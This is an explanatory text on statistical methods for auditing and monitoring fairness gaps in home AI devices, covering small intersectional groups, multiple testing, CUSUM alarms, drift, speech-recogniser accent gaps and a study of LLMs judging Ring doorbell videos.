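FairMon's alarms don't take the amount of data into account. Suppose a speaker carries out 90% of commands from each of two groups. After 50 commands per group, chance alone would push the observed gap above 10 points about 7% of the time, and the tool checks at many other moments too. Its "confidence" setting is the weight given to a starting assumption, not the probability that the estimate is right. If a group has 3 successes in 5 commands, a starting assumption of 90% with a weight of 20 changes its estimated rate from 60% to (3 + 18)/(5 + 20) = 84%. This reduces early swings in the chart, but it also pulls both groups' estimates towards the same value and can delay a justified alarm.

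The motivating example closest to home devices comes from Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*. Non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that understands them poorly, which leaves the company with even less of their speech for training. The paper's monitor tracks gaps that change as people react to a system, but whoever uses it must know in advance how much each event changes a group's average. For the voice assistant, the company would have to know how many people a failed command drives away. The researchers tested the monitor only on simulations, one of lending and one of a system that divides limited attention between places.

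### Small and intersecting groups

Many of the people most at risk belong to small groups. In an invented example, 20% of a speaker's users are over 70, 10% have a regional accent, and 2% are in both groups. The device carries out 60% of the commands from that 2% and 92% of everyone else's. The average for all users over 70 is 88.8%, only 3.2 points below younger users, and users with the accent average 6.4 points below those without it. Checking age and accent separately would therefore reveal two modest gaps but miss the 32-point gap for people in both groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) warns that a system can look fair for a few predefined groups and still be unfair to people in their intersections.

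An audit that checks every combination of attributes soon runs out of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and some of them may contain only a handful of people. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of the smallest group for which a result could show that a system puts it at a disadvantage. If 90% of all cases get a negative output, that group has 35 members, all with negative outputs. Suppose a doorbell names only 10% of visitors. Even if it had never named anyone from a certain group, 34 visits from that group would not be enough to establish a gap in statistical parity. The minimum is lower when negative outputs are rarer. If 30% of all cases get one, six negative outputs in a group of ten are enough.

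*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses "resolution limit" to mean the point at which the statistical uncertainty about a gap becomes larger than the gap. The paper proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the observed gap is 12 points and its interval runs from 4 to 20, the score is 4. If the interval runs from −3 to 27, the score is zero. That zero means only that the data have not established a gap, which could still be as large as 27 points, but a company could easily present it as proof of fairness.

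Evaluators often leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a way to keep them, by estimating each group's results partly from those of related groups. This was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, including for groups with fewer than 25 observations. For older users with a regional accent, such a method could draw on what the data show about age and about accent. But if the combination causes a problem that neither causes alone, and only a few recordings come from people with both, the estimate may miss that problem.

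A rule that requires companies to act only on statistically significant gaps can also discourage them from collecting data about small groups, because with little data they can avoid significant results. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics that also use hypothesis tests but are designed to encourage companies to collect more data.

### The price of testing many groups

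Even with enough data on each group, an auditor who tests many groups risks false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the device treats everyone equally. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes the same point about flagging individual groups.

For the betting test, the standard correction is to play a separate game for each of k groups and raise the target from 1/α to k/α. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) note in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* that the number of pairs needed then grows only with the logarithm of k. In the earlier example with rates of 95% and 85%, testing 20 groups raises the target to 400 and the requirement from 106 pairs to 212. Testing 1,000 groups requires about 350 pairs for each. The correction therefore requires fairly little extra data per group, and the main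 difficulty is finding 350 independent commands from each of a thousand groups.

Comparing every group with every other would require many more games, so Chugg and colleagues suggest comparing each group only with the next one in a list. Detecting a gap this way can be slow if the differences build up gradually. With success rates of 95%, 93%, 91%, 89% and 87% across five age groups, the youngest and oldest are 8 points apart, but each game compares two groups that are only 2 points apart.

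Bharti and colleagues studied how to combine evidence when an auditor only needs to know whether at least one group has a problem. The standard correction relies on the game with the highest wealth. Multiplying the wealth from all games is much faster when many groups are affected, because small amounts of evidence reinforce each other. In a simulation with 250 groups, 75% of them affected, the product typically reached its target within 50 rounds. When only a few groups were affected, it had not reached the target after 1,000 rounds, because losses in the other games cancelled the gains. Averaging the wealth works well in that case, so the researchers recommend adding half the average to half the product. This was nearly as fast as the better method in both situations.

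Multiplication is valid only if the games are independent. If an auditor compares every group with the same reference customers, a bad week for those customers affects all the games at once. Averaging does not require independence. With either method, an alarm shows that the device fails some group but not which one, so the auditor needs further tests before an engineer can fix the problem.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tries to identify the affected groups, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, so an auditor who flags 20 groups at a 5% limit should expect about one false alarm. The paper tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated observations divided among 26 groups. The sample size was fixed, so repeating the procedure every week would bring back the problem of repeated checking.

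*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) calculates limits on the gaps of many groups that hold for all the groups at once. It uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. The method can flag groups that a model serves badly and certify others that it serves adequately, even for an infinite collection of groups, such as every possible age range. An auditor of home devices would have to redraw whole households instead of single commands to preserve the correlation within each home.

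All these corrections require the auditor to define the groups before looking at the results. In practice, a complaint or a strange recording may first draw attention to a group. The Alexa researchers chose their census category because it had a large difference in confidence, so an ordinary test on the same data would have exaggerated the evidence for a gap. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a test for audits in which the auditor can choose both the groups and the next cases to sample along the way. An auditor who notices several failures among children with a lisp could then look for more recordings from that group and bet on those. The auditor can use the earlier failures to set the stake, but only new outcomes add to the wealth.

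## How gaps change over time and across households

A gap that an auditor measures in March may have closed or doubled by September. *Fairness drift* is a change in a gap after deployment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a 2022 paper on clinical AI, uses the term more narrowly, for a model whose performance changes by different amounts in different groups. In homes, a gap can also change even when the model works as well as before for every kind of speaker.

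### Four causes of fairness drift

Fairness drift in a home product can come from a model update, a change in who uses the product, a change inside a home, or personalisation. An update usually causes a sudden change in fairness gaps on a known date, because many homes receive the new software at about the same time. The mix of users tends to change more slowly. A discount may bring in thousands of older customers, a launch in a new region may bring in users with a new accent, or people the product serves badly may stop using it.

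Homes change at different times. A family puts a television next to the speaker, a lodger moves in, or a stroke slurs a resident's speech. People also age, which complicates the advice to follow a fixed set of users. Suppose a speaker carries out 60% of six-year-olds' commands, and the rate rises by 4 percentage points with each year of age, to 80% for eleven-year-olds. With equal numbers at each age, the average for children aged 6 to 11 is 70%, and it stays at 70% as the oldest leave the group and new six-year-olds join. But the average for a fixed panel of the same children would rise from 70% to 74% in a year, even if the software did not change. An auditor who uses a panel should therefore compare children of the same age in different years.

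Personalisation gives each home a slightly different system. If a speech recogniser adapts to the voices in a home, it learns most from the people who talk most. In a hypothetical home, the system might start by carrying out 90% of the parents' commands and 70% of their child's, and reach 96% and 74% after a year. Both rates improve, but the gap grows from 20 points to 22. Pre-release evaluation cannot reveal this change, but a manufacturer could measure it by leaving personalisation off in a random sample of homes and comparing their gaps with those in personalised homes.

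Statisticians classify drift by what changes in the data. Besides covariate shift and label shift, there is *concept drift*, in which the correct answer to the same input changes. If a band releases a song called "Fifteen Minutes", a request for fifteen minutes may no longer be a request for a timer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate statistical test for each kind of change, followed by a test of whether performance has suffered. One of the tests compares how correct and incorrect outputs are spread across different kinds of cases before and after release. It can flag a change in one subgroup even when the overall success rate stays the same.

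The proposal concerns models that make clinical predictions, and it leaves some difficult problems open. When label shift and concept drift happen together, the tests need extra labelled data to tell them apart. Slow deterioration in a small subgroup is also hard to detect. Monitoring is uncommon even in medicine. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

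### Breaking down a changing gap

The remedy depends on why the gap changed. A company can withdraw a bad update, but if its customers have changed, it has to improve the model for the new customers. Suppose a smart speaker always carries out 95% of Group A's commands. Group B includes people with two accents, X and Y, and the table shows four situations.

| | Success with accent X | Success with accent Y | Accent Y's share of Group B's commands | Group B overall | Gap with Group A |
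|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 75% | 20% | 91% | 4 points |
| More commands in accent Y | 95% | 75% | 50% | 85% | 10 points |
| Bad update | 95% | 45% | 20% | 85% | 10 points |
| Bad update, and fewer commands in accent Y | 95% | 55% | 10% | 91% | 4 points |

The second and third rows have the same overall figures, although in the second the model is unchanged and in the third an update has made it much worse for speakers of accent Y. Demographers have long used a simple breakdown to separate such cases when they compare death rates. It splits the change in a group's success rate into two parts:

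part due to the mix = sum over accents of (change in share × average success rate)

part due to success rates = sum over accents of (average share × change in success rate)

Each average is of the earlier and later values. In the second row, accent Y's share rises by 0.3 and accent X's falls by 0.3, so the change in mix contributes 0.3 × 75 − 0.3 × 95 = −6 points and success rates contribute nothing. In the third row, the mix contributes nothing and success rates contribute 0.2 × (45 − 75) = −6 points. In the last row, the mix contributes +3 points and success rates contribute −3. The overall gap is unchanged only because many of the people the update harmed now say less to the device.

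Breaking down results by accent requires knowing the accent behind each command. If a company infers accents with a model and also replaces that model, the new one may label some recordings differently, making the mix of accents appear to change when it hasn't. A fall in accent Y's success rate also doesn't prove that an update caused it, because the speakers of accent Y may now include more children.

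A company can test an update more directly in two ways. If it still has old recordings, it can replay them through the old and new versions. Otherwise, it can release the update to a randomly chosen half of homes first. Suppose the gap was 4 points everywhere and a month later is 9 points in the updated homes and 6 in the others. The update then accounts for about 3 points of the increase, and the other 2 come from something that affected both halves. The homes have to be chosen at random because if the newest devices get the update first, the comparison also reflects who buys new devices.

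### Eleven years of drift in surgical predictions

The longest record of fairness drift comes from hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities to study models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on 2013 data and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a detector showed that its predicted probabilities had become less accurate for patients overall. This happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

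Accuracy gaps between groups changed even in the models that nobody updated. The unchanged pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. Recalibration made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration returned this gap to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the model predicting death, and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

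The gap between men and women narrowed under the unchanged pneumonia model because its probabilities became less accurate for men while staying about the same for women. Recalibrating the model helped men more, leaving a larger gap than there would have been without recalibration. Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update designed for the average patient was in practice designed for men. A company that tracked only the gap would have mistaken the model's decline for an improvement, so a monitor should show each group's rate as well as the difference.

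Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They examined many measures without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Their samples allowed them to compare only two racial groups. Hospitals also learn within 30 days whether a prediction was right, while the maker of a smart speaker may never find out.

### CUSUM alarms

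To notice a change soon after it begins, a company needs a rule for raising an alarm. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time. Each week the monitor updates a running total C:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + this week's gap − baseline gap − allowance)

The baseline is the gap in a period when the product was working normally. The allowance is a small deviation that the monitor ignores. The monitor raises an alarm when C reaches a chosen level.

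With a baseline gap of 5 points, an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 10, a gap that stays at 5 keeps C at zero. If the gap rises to 8 points, each week adds 8 − 5 − 1 = 2, so C reaches 10 and triggers the alarm in the fifth week. A rise to 15 points would trigger it in the second week. A single week at 12 points would add 6 to C, which would then fall by 2 a week if the gap dropped to 4, or by 1 a week if it returned to 5. A permanent rise to 6 points would never trigger the alarm, because the increase equals the allowance.

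Real weekly gaps are noisy, so raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. The following figures use a standard approximation with the same baseline and allowance. They assume that chance variation in the measured weekly gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points, which corresponds to roughly 150 independent commands per group.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm when the gap stays at 5 points | Average delay after a rise to 8 points |
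|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 10 | 72 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 15 | 250 weeks | 8.1 weeks |
| 20 | 800 weeks | 10.6 weeks |

Raising the CUSUM alarm threshold from 10 to 20 makes false alarms about eleven times rarer but roughly doubles the detection delay. CUSUM makes false alarms infrequent, but unlike an anytime-valid test, it does not limit the chance of ever having one.

The same alarm level can produce far more false alarms for a group that gives fewer commands. If a group gives only about 38 independent commands a week, the noise doubles to 6 points, and a level of 10 produces a false alarm every 11 weeks on average instead of every 72. If a company copied its settings from a large group to a small one, its staff would soon ignore the small group's alarms.

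### KAISEN's test of a fairness monitor

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how hard it is to transfer an alarm level. Their CUSUM monitor tracks the equalized odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They used only synthetic data, generating three separate random cohorts of patients for each of 16 diseases, for a total of 48 runs. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients, and the first eight windows served as the baseline. At window 20, they began to suppress correct positive predictions for the disadvantaged group, which widened the gap.

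The alarm level was four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap during the baseline period, with a fixed minimum.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
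| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

At the middle setting, the model assessed about 3,000 patients between the change and the monitor detecting it. The average delay at the strictest setting makes the monitor look better than it was, because it leaves out the ten changes that the monitor never detected.

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The cohort with most of the missed changes had the noisiest baseline. Because the alarm level depended on that noise, the monitor was least sensitive where the change was hardest to see. Roy and colleagues conclude that an operator who tunes the alarm on one population and uses it on another may get a quite different mix of errors, and they do not recommend a default setting. For a home product, it is safer to set a separate alarm level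 for each country and group, and to set it again when the customer base changes.

Three cohorts are too few to show how common such failures are. The researchers also introduced a large change themselves and knew the correct answer for every patient. A real gap in a smart speaker may widen more slowly, and errors in the reference labels would add noise.

A CUSUM that starts from a baseline also treats the product's gap at launch as normal. If a speaker's gap is 15 points at release and stays there, the alarm will never sound. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) avoids this by adding up the excess over a fixed limit of 10 points. If the limit were instead the 3-point tolerance from the earlier audit example, with an allowance of 1, a constant gap of 5 points would add 1 point each week and trigger an alarm set at 10 in the tenth week.

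Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, mostly from credit, justice, education and health, after adjusting each model to reduce its statistical parity gap. The monitor flagged nine within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into a simulated relapse and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap peaked near 13 points but did not stay high long enough to trigger a flag. Narla fixed the size of each relapse in advance, so the results don't show how often real products relapse.

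In one criminal justice dataset in the study, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups was 100 percentage points, but it fell to 29.6 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Anyone who tracks such a gap across many groups may mostly be measuring chance results in the smallest one.

### Measures that drift when base rates change

Sometimes a gap changes because the events themselves have become more or less common. A group's *base rate* is the share of its cases that merit a positive output. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out what happens when base rates change within groups, while each group's cases that merit a positive output still look as they did before, and so do its cases that don't.

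Suppose a home robot sends an alert for 90% of real falls and for 2% of harmless events, such as someone sitting down heavily. At first, falls make up 5% of the events it assesses in both Group A and Group B. Then a fall-prevention programme reduces that share to 1% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that are real falls (base rate) | 5% | 5% | 1% |
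| Real falls that trigger an alert (equal opportunity) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless events that trigger an alert | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All events that trigger an alert (statistical parity) | 6.4% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Alerts that are real falls (predictive parity) | 70% | 70% | 31% |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds do not change, because they look separately at real falls and harmless events. Statistical parity changes because, with π as the base rate,

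share of events that trigger an alert = π × 90% + (1 − π) × 2%

*Predictive parity*, which requires a positive output to be equally likely to be correct in each group, changes even more. Two in three alerts in Group B are now false, so a carer there may begin to ignore them, even though the robot recognises falls as well as before.

Asiaee and Aryan also proved that adjusting the robot once cannot solve the problem. If a model with fixed thresholds satisfies statistical parity before and after a change in base rates, then either it cannot distinguish positive cases from negative ones at all, or the base rates have changed in one exact proportion. In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points while the statistical parity gap grew from near zero to over 20 points. They also estimated the new base rates from unlabelled data and reset each group's threshold. In one simulation,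 this cut the statistical parity gap from 10.6 points to 2 but raised the equalized odds gap from 2.9 to about 15.

The researchers built their test data to satisfy the assumption, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show that real homes behave this way. The accent example breaks the assumption because Group B's real commands sound different once accent Y becomes more common, and the rate used for equal opportunity falls from 91% to 85%. A television that drowns out speech also breaks it, but one that only sets off the wake-word detector more often may not. If a well-measured equal opportunity gap changes by more than chance would explain, something other than base rates has changed, and the company should look at its model and the kinds of speech it receives.

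### Sixteen speech recognisers from 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accent gaps in speech recognition close on their own as newer models are released. It covered 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. The researchers ran each system on eight datasets of English speech in different accents, drawn from four collections of recordings. None of the developers had used these datasets to evaluate their systems, so the systems could not have been tuned to do well on them.

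For each dataset, the researchers compared the accent with the highest average word error rate with a standard accent, either mainstream US English or standard southern British English. Averaged over the whole period, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English compared with US English in readings from *The Little Prince*.

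The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. One is L2-Arctic, which contains recordings of Vietnamese and other second-language speakers of English. Even the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. The other dataset covers accents of the British Isles. Its gap shrank over most of the period but grew with each of the latest releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap of about 9 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

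Progress was uneven, and later systems were sometimes much worse than earlier ones. To measure this, Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one made more errors on an accent and averaged the increases.

| Dataset | Worst-served accent | Average increase in word error rate for that accent (points) | Average increase for the standard accent (points) | Statistically significant difference |
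|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 | Yes |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | No |
| OpenSLR-83 (British Isles) | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 | No |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 | Yes |
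| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 | Yes |

The largest single regression was 65 points, between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and the next system in the series, Meta's MMS. It occurred on the second list of hearing-test sentences read by people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. On the first list, the same change of system added 45 points. Meta built MMS to transcribe more than a thousand languages, so accuracy in English was not its main priority.

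Metzger and colleagues think how developers test their systems explains the pattern. The technical reports for the 16 systems contain 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, only 12 of which consider accents at all. Every developer would notice if a new system failed on mainstream US English, but they could easily miss a failure on Nkore-accented English.

The study gives stronger evidence that progress is unreliable than that gaps are not shrinking. With 16 systems, a trend must be fairly strong (a correlation of about 0.5) to be significant, so some of the other six gaps may also be narrowing. Choosing the accent with the highest error rate makes each gap larger than a typical one. The average increase is calculated from every pair of systems, so one bad release adds an increase for each better system that came before it.

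The systems also come from different teams with different aims, as the researchers acknowledge, so going from Whisper to MMS isn't an update to one product. But a home assistant can undergo a similar change when its maker replaces an old recogniser with a new kind of model. An average can then hide a large rise in errors for a small group. Suppose an accent makes up 1% of the words in a company's test set and its word error rate rises by 65 points, while the rate for everyone else falls by 1 point. The average falls by about a third of a point, so the new model looks better.

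A manufacturer can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of recordings for each accent, testing every new model on all of them, and refusing to release a model that is worse for any accent by more than a set amount. This rule would probably have stopped a 65-point regression, but it only protects accents the manufacturer has recorded. The manufacturer should also release new models gradually and keep the old one available.

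Metzger and colleagues tested models on recordings, not in homes. Most of the recordings were of people reading prepared text, with no wake word, television or family talking in the background. In a home, a language model given the names of the lamps may correct some of the recogniser's mistakes, and personalisation may correct others. The results therefore show how much changing the model can affect accuracy for an accent, but not how many commands would fail in a home after an update.

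### Detecting drift when data stay in each home

If recordings never leave the home, the device has to check for drift itself and report only the result. Researchers have studied a similar problem in *federated learning*, in which many devices improve a shared model by sharing model updates instead of their data. *FedDAA* (2025) has each device check whether the relationship between its inputs and their correct answers has changed, then sorts the devices into those with drift and those without. A manufacturer that used this idea would learn how many homes had drift. But the check requires correct answers, which a smart speaker rarely has, so the speaker would have to rely on substitutes such as repeated commands.

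*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) also proposes a way to find devices whose data differ from the rest without seeing the data, and suggests that running the check every few rounds may be enough. It notes that a device can stand out because of an attack, labelling errors or a real change in its data. The cause matters for fairness because a manufacturer that excluded every unusual home from training to protect the shared model might exclude the homes whose residents have the rarest accents, and the next version would serve them even worse.

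The set of homes that report can also change. *FedEve* (2025) uses the term *period drift* for the deviation that occurs when the devices chosen for one round of training differ from the whole population. The same thing can happen in monitoring. Suppose the gap is 4 points in homes with good internet connections and 12 points in homes with poor ones. If a quarter of the reporting homes have poor connections, the combined gap is 6 points. After a week of network trouble, only 5% of the reports might come from such homes, and the combined gap would drop to 4.4 points even though the gap within each type of home stayed the same. The company can correct for this by weighting each type of home by its share of all customers, as long as enough homes of each type still report.

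Averaging across homes can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose every home has a gap of 5 points between its adults and its child, and each home gives the same number of commands. An update doubles the gap to 10 points in half of the homes and removes it in the other half. The average is still 5 points, so a CUSUM monitor of the average will not detect either change.

A single home has too little data for its device to measure reliably how much its own gap has changed. If the child and an adult each give 50 commands before the update and 50 after it, and their true success rates stay at about 80% and 95%, about 29% of homes would report a rise in the gap of more than 5 points by chance alone. With the opposite changes described above, about 32% would. A company could hardly tell these two cases apart with 1,000 homes, although it could with 10,000.

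Combining homes that have something relevant in common is much easier. If the gap grew by 5 points in homes with personalisation on and fell by 5 points to zero in homes with it off, separate totals for the two settings would show both changes. Each device can add its software version, model and settings to its report without sending any speech. However, the manufacturer must choose these categories before the data arrive, because it cannot split a combined total later.

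## When a measured gap shows unequal treatment

A measured gap is evidence of unequal treatment only if the compared cases are alike in the relevant respects, the system rather than its surroundings causes the gap, and the difference matters to the people affected. An auditor can rule out chance and correct for errors in a proxy without knowing whether these conditions hold.

Suppose a smart speaker carries out 95% of Group A's commands and 88% of Group B's. Group B may ask for more songs with foreign titles, while Group A mostly sets timers, so the auditor can compare the groups on each type of command separately. Group B's homes may also be noisier. To separate the effect of the voices from that of the rooms, the auditor can play recordings from both groups in the same quiet room, and then again with a television on. If the speaker recognises both groups' commands equally well in each setting,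 the gap comes from household noise rather than from how the speaker handles the voices.

Whether the gap matters depends on the consequences of a failure and whose interests the auditor considers. If a doorbell camera recommends calling the police more often in one neighbourhood, residents there may get more protection from burglars, but innocent visitors are more likely to face armed officers.

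### A gap that comes from old devices

In the following invented example, new speakers carry out 95% of commands and old ones 80%, whoever is talking.

| | Success on new speakers | Success on old speakers | Share of commands given to new speakers | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Group B | 95% | 80% | 30% | 84.5% |

Group A's overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, and Group B's is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, and Group B's commands fail almost twice as often as Group A's. But the two groups have the same success rate when they use the same kind of speaker.

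To adjust for device age, an auditor calculates what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of devices. If 55% of each group's commands went to new speakers, both groups would score 88.25%, so the adjusted gap is zero. The calculation works only if both groups use both kinds of device. If nobody in Group B owned a new speaker, the auditor would have to guess how well new speakers recognize Group B's commands.

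The choice can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose the recogniser also works slightly worse for Group B, with success rates of 93% on new speakers and 78% on old ones. Group B's overall rate is then 82.5%, which makes the unadjusted gap 9.5 points and the adjusted gap 2. With a 3-point tolerance, the speaker passes the audit only if the gap is adjusted.

### The dispute over adjustment

People who favour adjusting for device age can point out that it helps to find the fault. In the original example, retraining the recogniser on Group B's speech would not narrow the gap, because it already recognises both groups' speech equally well on the same hardware. Adjustment also makes it easier to compare manufacturers. Without it, a company whose speakers last ten years could look less fair than a competitor whose speakers break after three. A company could also close the unadjusted gap by switching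 off every old speaker. Both groups would then have a 95% success rate, but many people in Group B would have no speaker.

The argument against adjusting for device age depends on why Group B has older devices. If its members have lower incomes and so replace their speakers less often, device age is a *mediator*, a variable through which low income leads to worse service. A *confounder*, by contrast, affects both group membership and the outcome, or is related to them for some other outside reason. Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect that the auditor may want to measure. The manufacturer also influences this part, since it sets prices and decides how long to support old models.

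Subscriptions raise the same issue. Amazon (2025, updated August 2026) says Ring's written video descriptions are available only to customers on its Pro and Pro Intelligence plans. An auditor who compared only those subscribers could find the descriptions equally accurate for every group and not notice that one group rarely had them.

An auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a gap shows unequal treatment. Suppose a recogniser is highly confident about 90% of Group A's commands and 60% of Group B's. In both groups, 97% of high-confidence commands succeed and 70% of the others do. The overall success rates are 94.3% for Group A and 86.2% for Group B, but the gap disappears when the auditor compares commands with the same confidence. Adjusting for confidence uses the same arithmetic as adjusting for device age, but here it would be a mistake. The recogniser is less confident about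 Group B's commands because it understands them less well, so the adjustment hides the fault that the audit is meant to find.

The unadjusted gap is the better starting point for judging how well customers are served, because it reflects the service they actually get. The adjusted gap is more useful for deciding what to repair. An audit that reports only one of them should explain why.

Even the adjusted figures do not prove that old hardware causes the failures, since old speakers may also tend to be in noisier rooms. The manufacturer could test this by giving new speakers to a random half of the homes that have old ones. If the success rate in those homes rose from 80% to only 88%, while the rate in the other half stayed the same, the hardware would account for 8 of the 15 points between old and new speakers, and other differences between the homes would account for the remaining 7.

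### The study of 928 Ring videos

The best-known test of AI models on real home footage illustrates all these difficulties. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 videos that Ring owners had posted publicly in 2019. All three models have since been superseded, so the results don't describe current products.

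Each video came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area, lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators recorded the person's apparent gender and skin tone, whether it was day or night, and which of six activities the video showed. Three of the activities were crimes (theft, home break-ins and vehicle break-ins), which made up 39% of the videos. The researchers added census data about the neighbourhood but did not give it to the models.

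The researchers sent each model up to ten frames per video and described them as showing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They used two prompts, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?", and requested a yes or no with a reason for each. They ran each prompt three times per video, which produced 2,784 responses per model and prompt.

| Model and question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
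|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, crime | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4, police | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini, crime | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini, police | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude, crime | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude, police | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini never identified a crime but recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. For videos in which the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 still recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its responses (not counting refusals), Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%.

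The researchers compared neighbourhoods using a linear regression, which estimates how the chance of a "yes" changes with one factor while the others stay the same. They adjusted for activity, time of day, skin tone, gender and the neighbourhood's typical age, income, home price and share of homeowners. All three models recommended calling the police less often as the share of white residents rose, although the result for Claude was not statistically significant. In a neighbourhood with 80% white residents, the estimated chance of a "yes" was lower than in an otherwise similar one with 20%, by about 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 9 for Gemini.

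The GPT-4 estimate is based on only 257 videos because the model refused to answer 81% of the police prompts. It refused more often when a video showed a crime (85%) than when it didn't (78%), so the remaining videos are not a random sample.

Gemini's result depends on the adjustment. The regression found it less likely to recommend calling the police in majority-white neighbourhoods, but in the raw counts it answered "yes" slightly more often for those neighbourhoods, in 46.6% of responses against 45.4% for the others. The difference was much larger for videos of crimes, at 64.7% against 51.8%. Home ownership may explain the reversal. Gemini recommended the police more often in neighbourhoods with more homeowners, and if majority-white neighbourhoods had more of them, holding ownership fixed would lower the estimate for white neighbourhoods. Whether to hold it fixed is the same question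 as with device age. The regression result therefore applies only when comparing videos and neighbourhoods that are similar in the other measured respects.

### What a skin-tone test would have missed

None of the three models recommended calling the police more often for people with dark skin. GPT-4 and Claude showed no significant difference by skin tone. Gemini was about 6 percentage points less likely to answer "yes" for dark-skinned people, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers. A company that tested only for skin tone would have found no disadvantage for dark-skinned visitors and might have stopped testing.

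A gap between neighbourhoods can look much smaller in a comparison by skin tone. GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 17% of its answers for majority-white neighbourhoods and 25% for the others. Suppose these rates applied regardless of skin tone, and that 60% of the videos of dark-skinned people and 40% of the videos of light-skinned people came from neighbourhoods that were not majority-white. The rates would then be 21.8% for dark-skinned people and 20.2% for light-skinned people. The 8-point gap between neighbourhoods would appear as a 1.6-point gap by skin tone, well within a 3-point tolerance.

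Companies tend to look for the biases they already expect. In *Study*, a news article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, Calacci predicted that companies might test for skin-tone bias but would probably overlook bias by neighbourhood.

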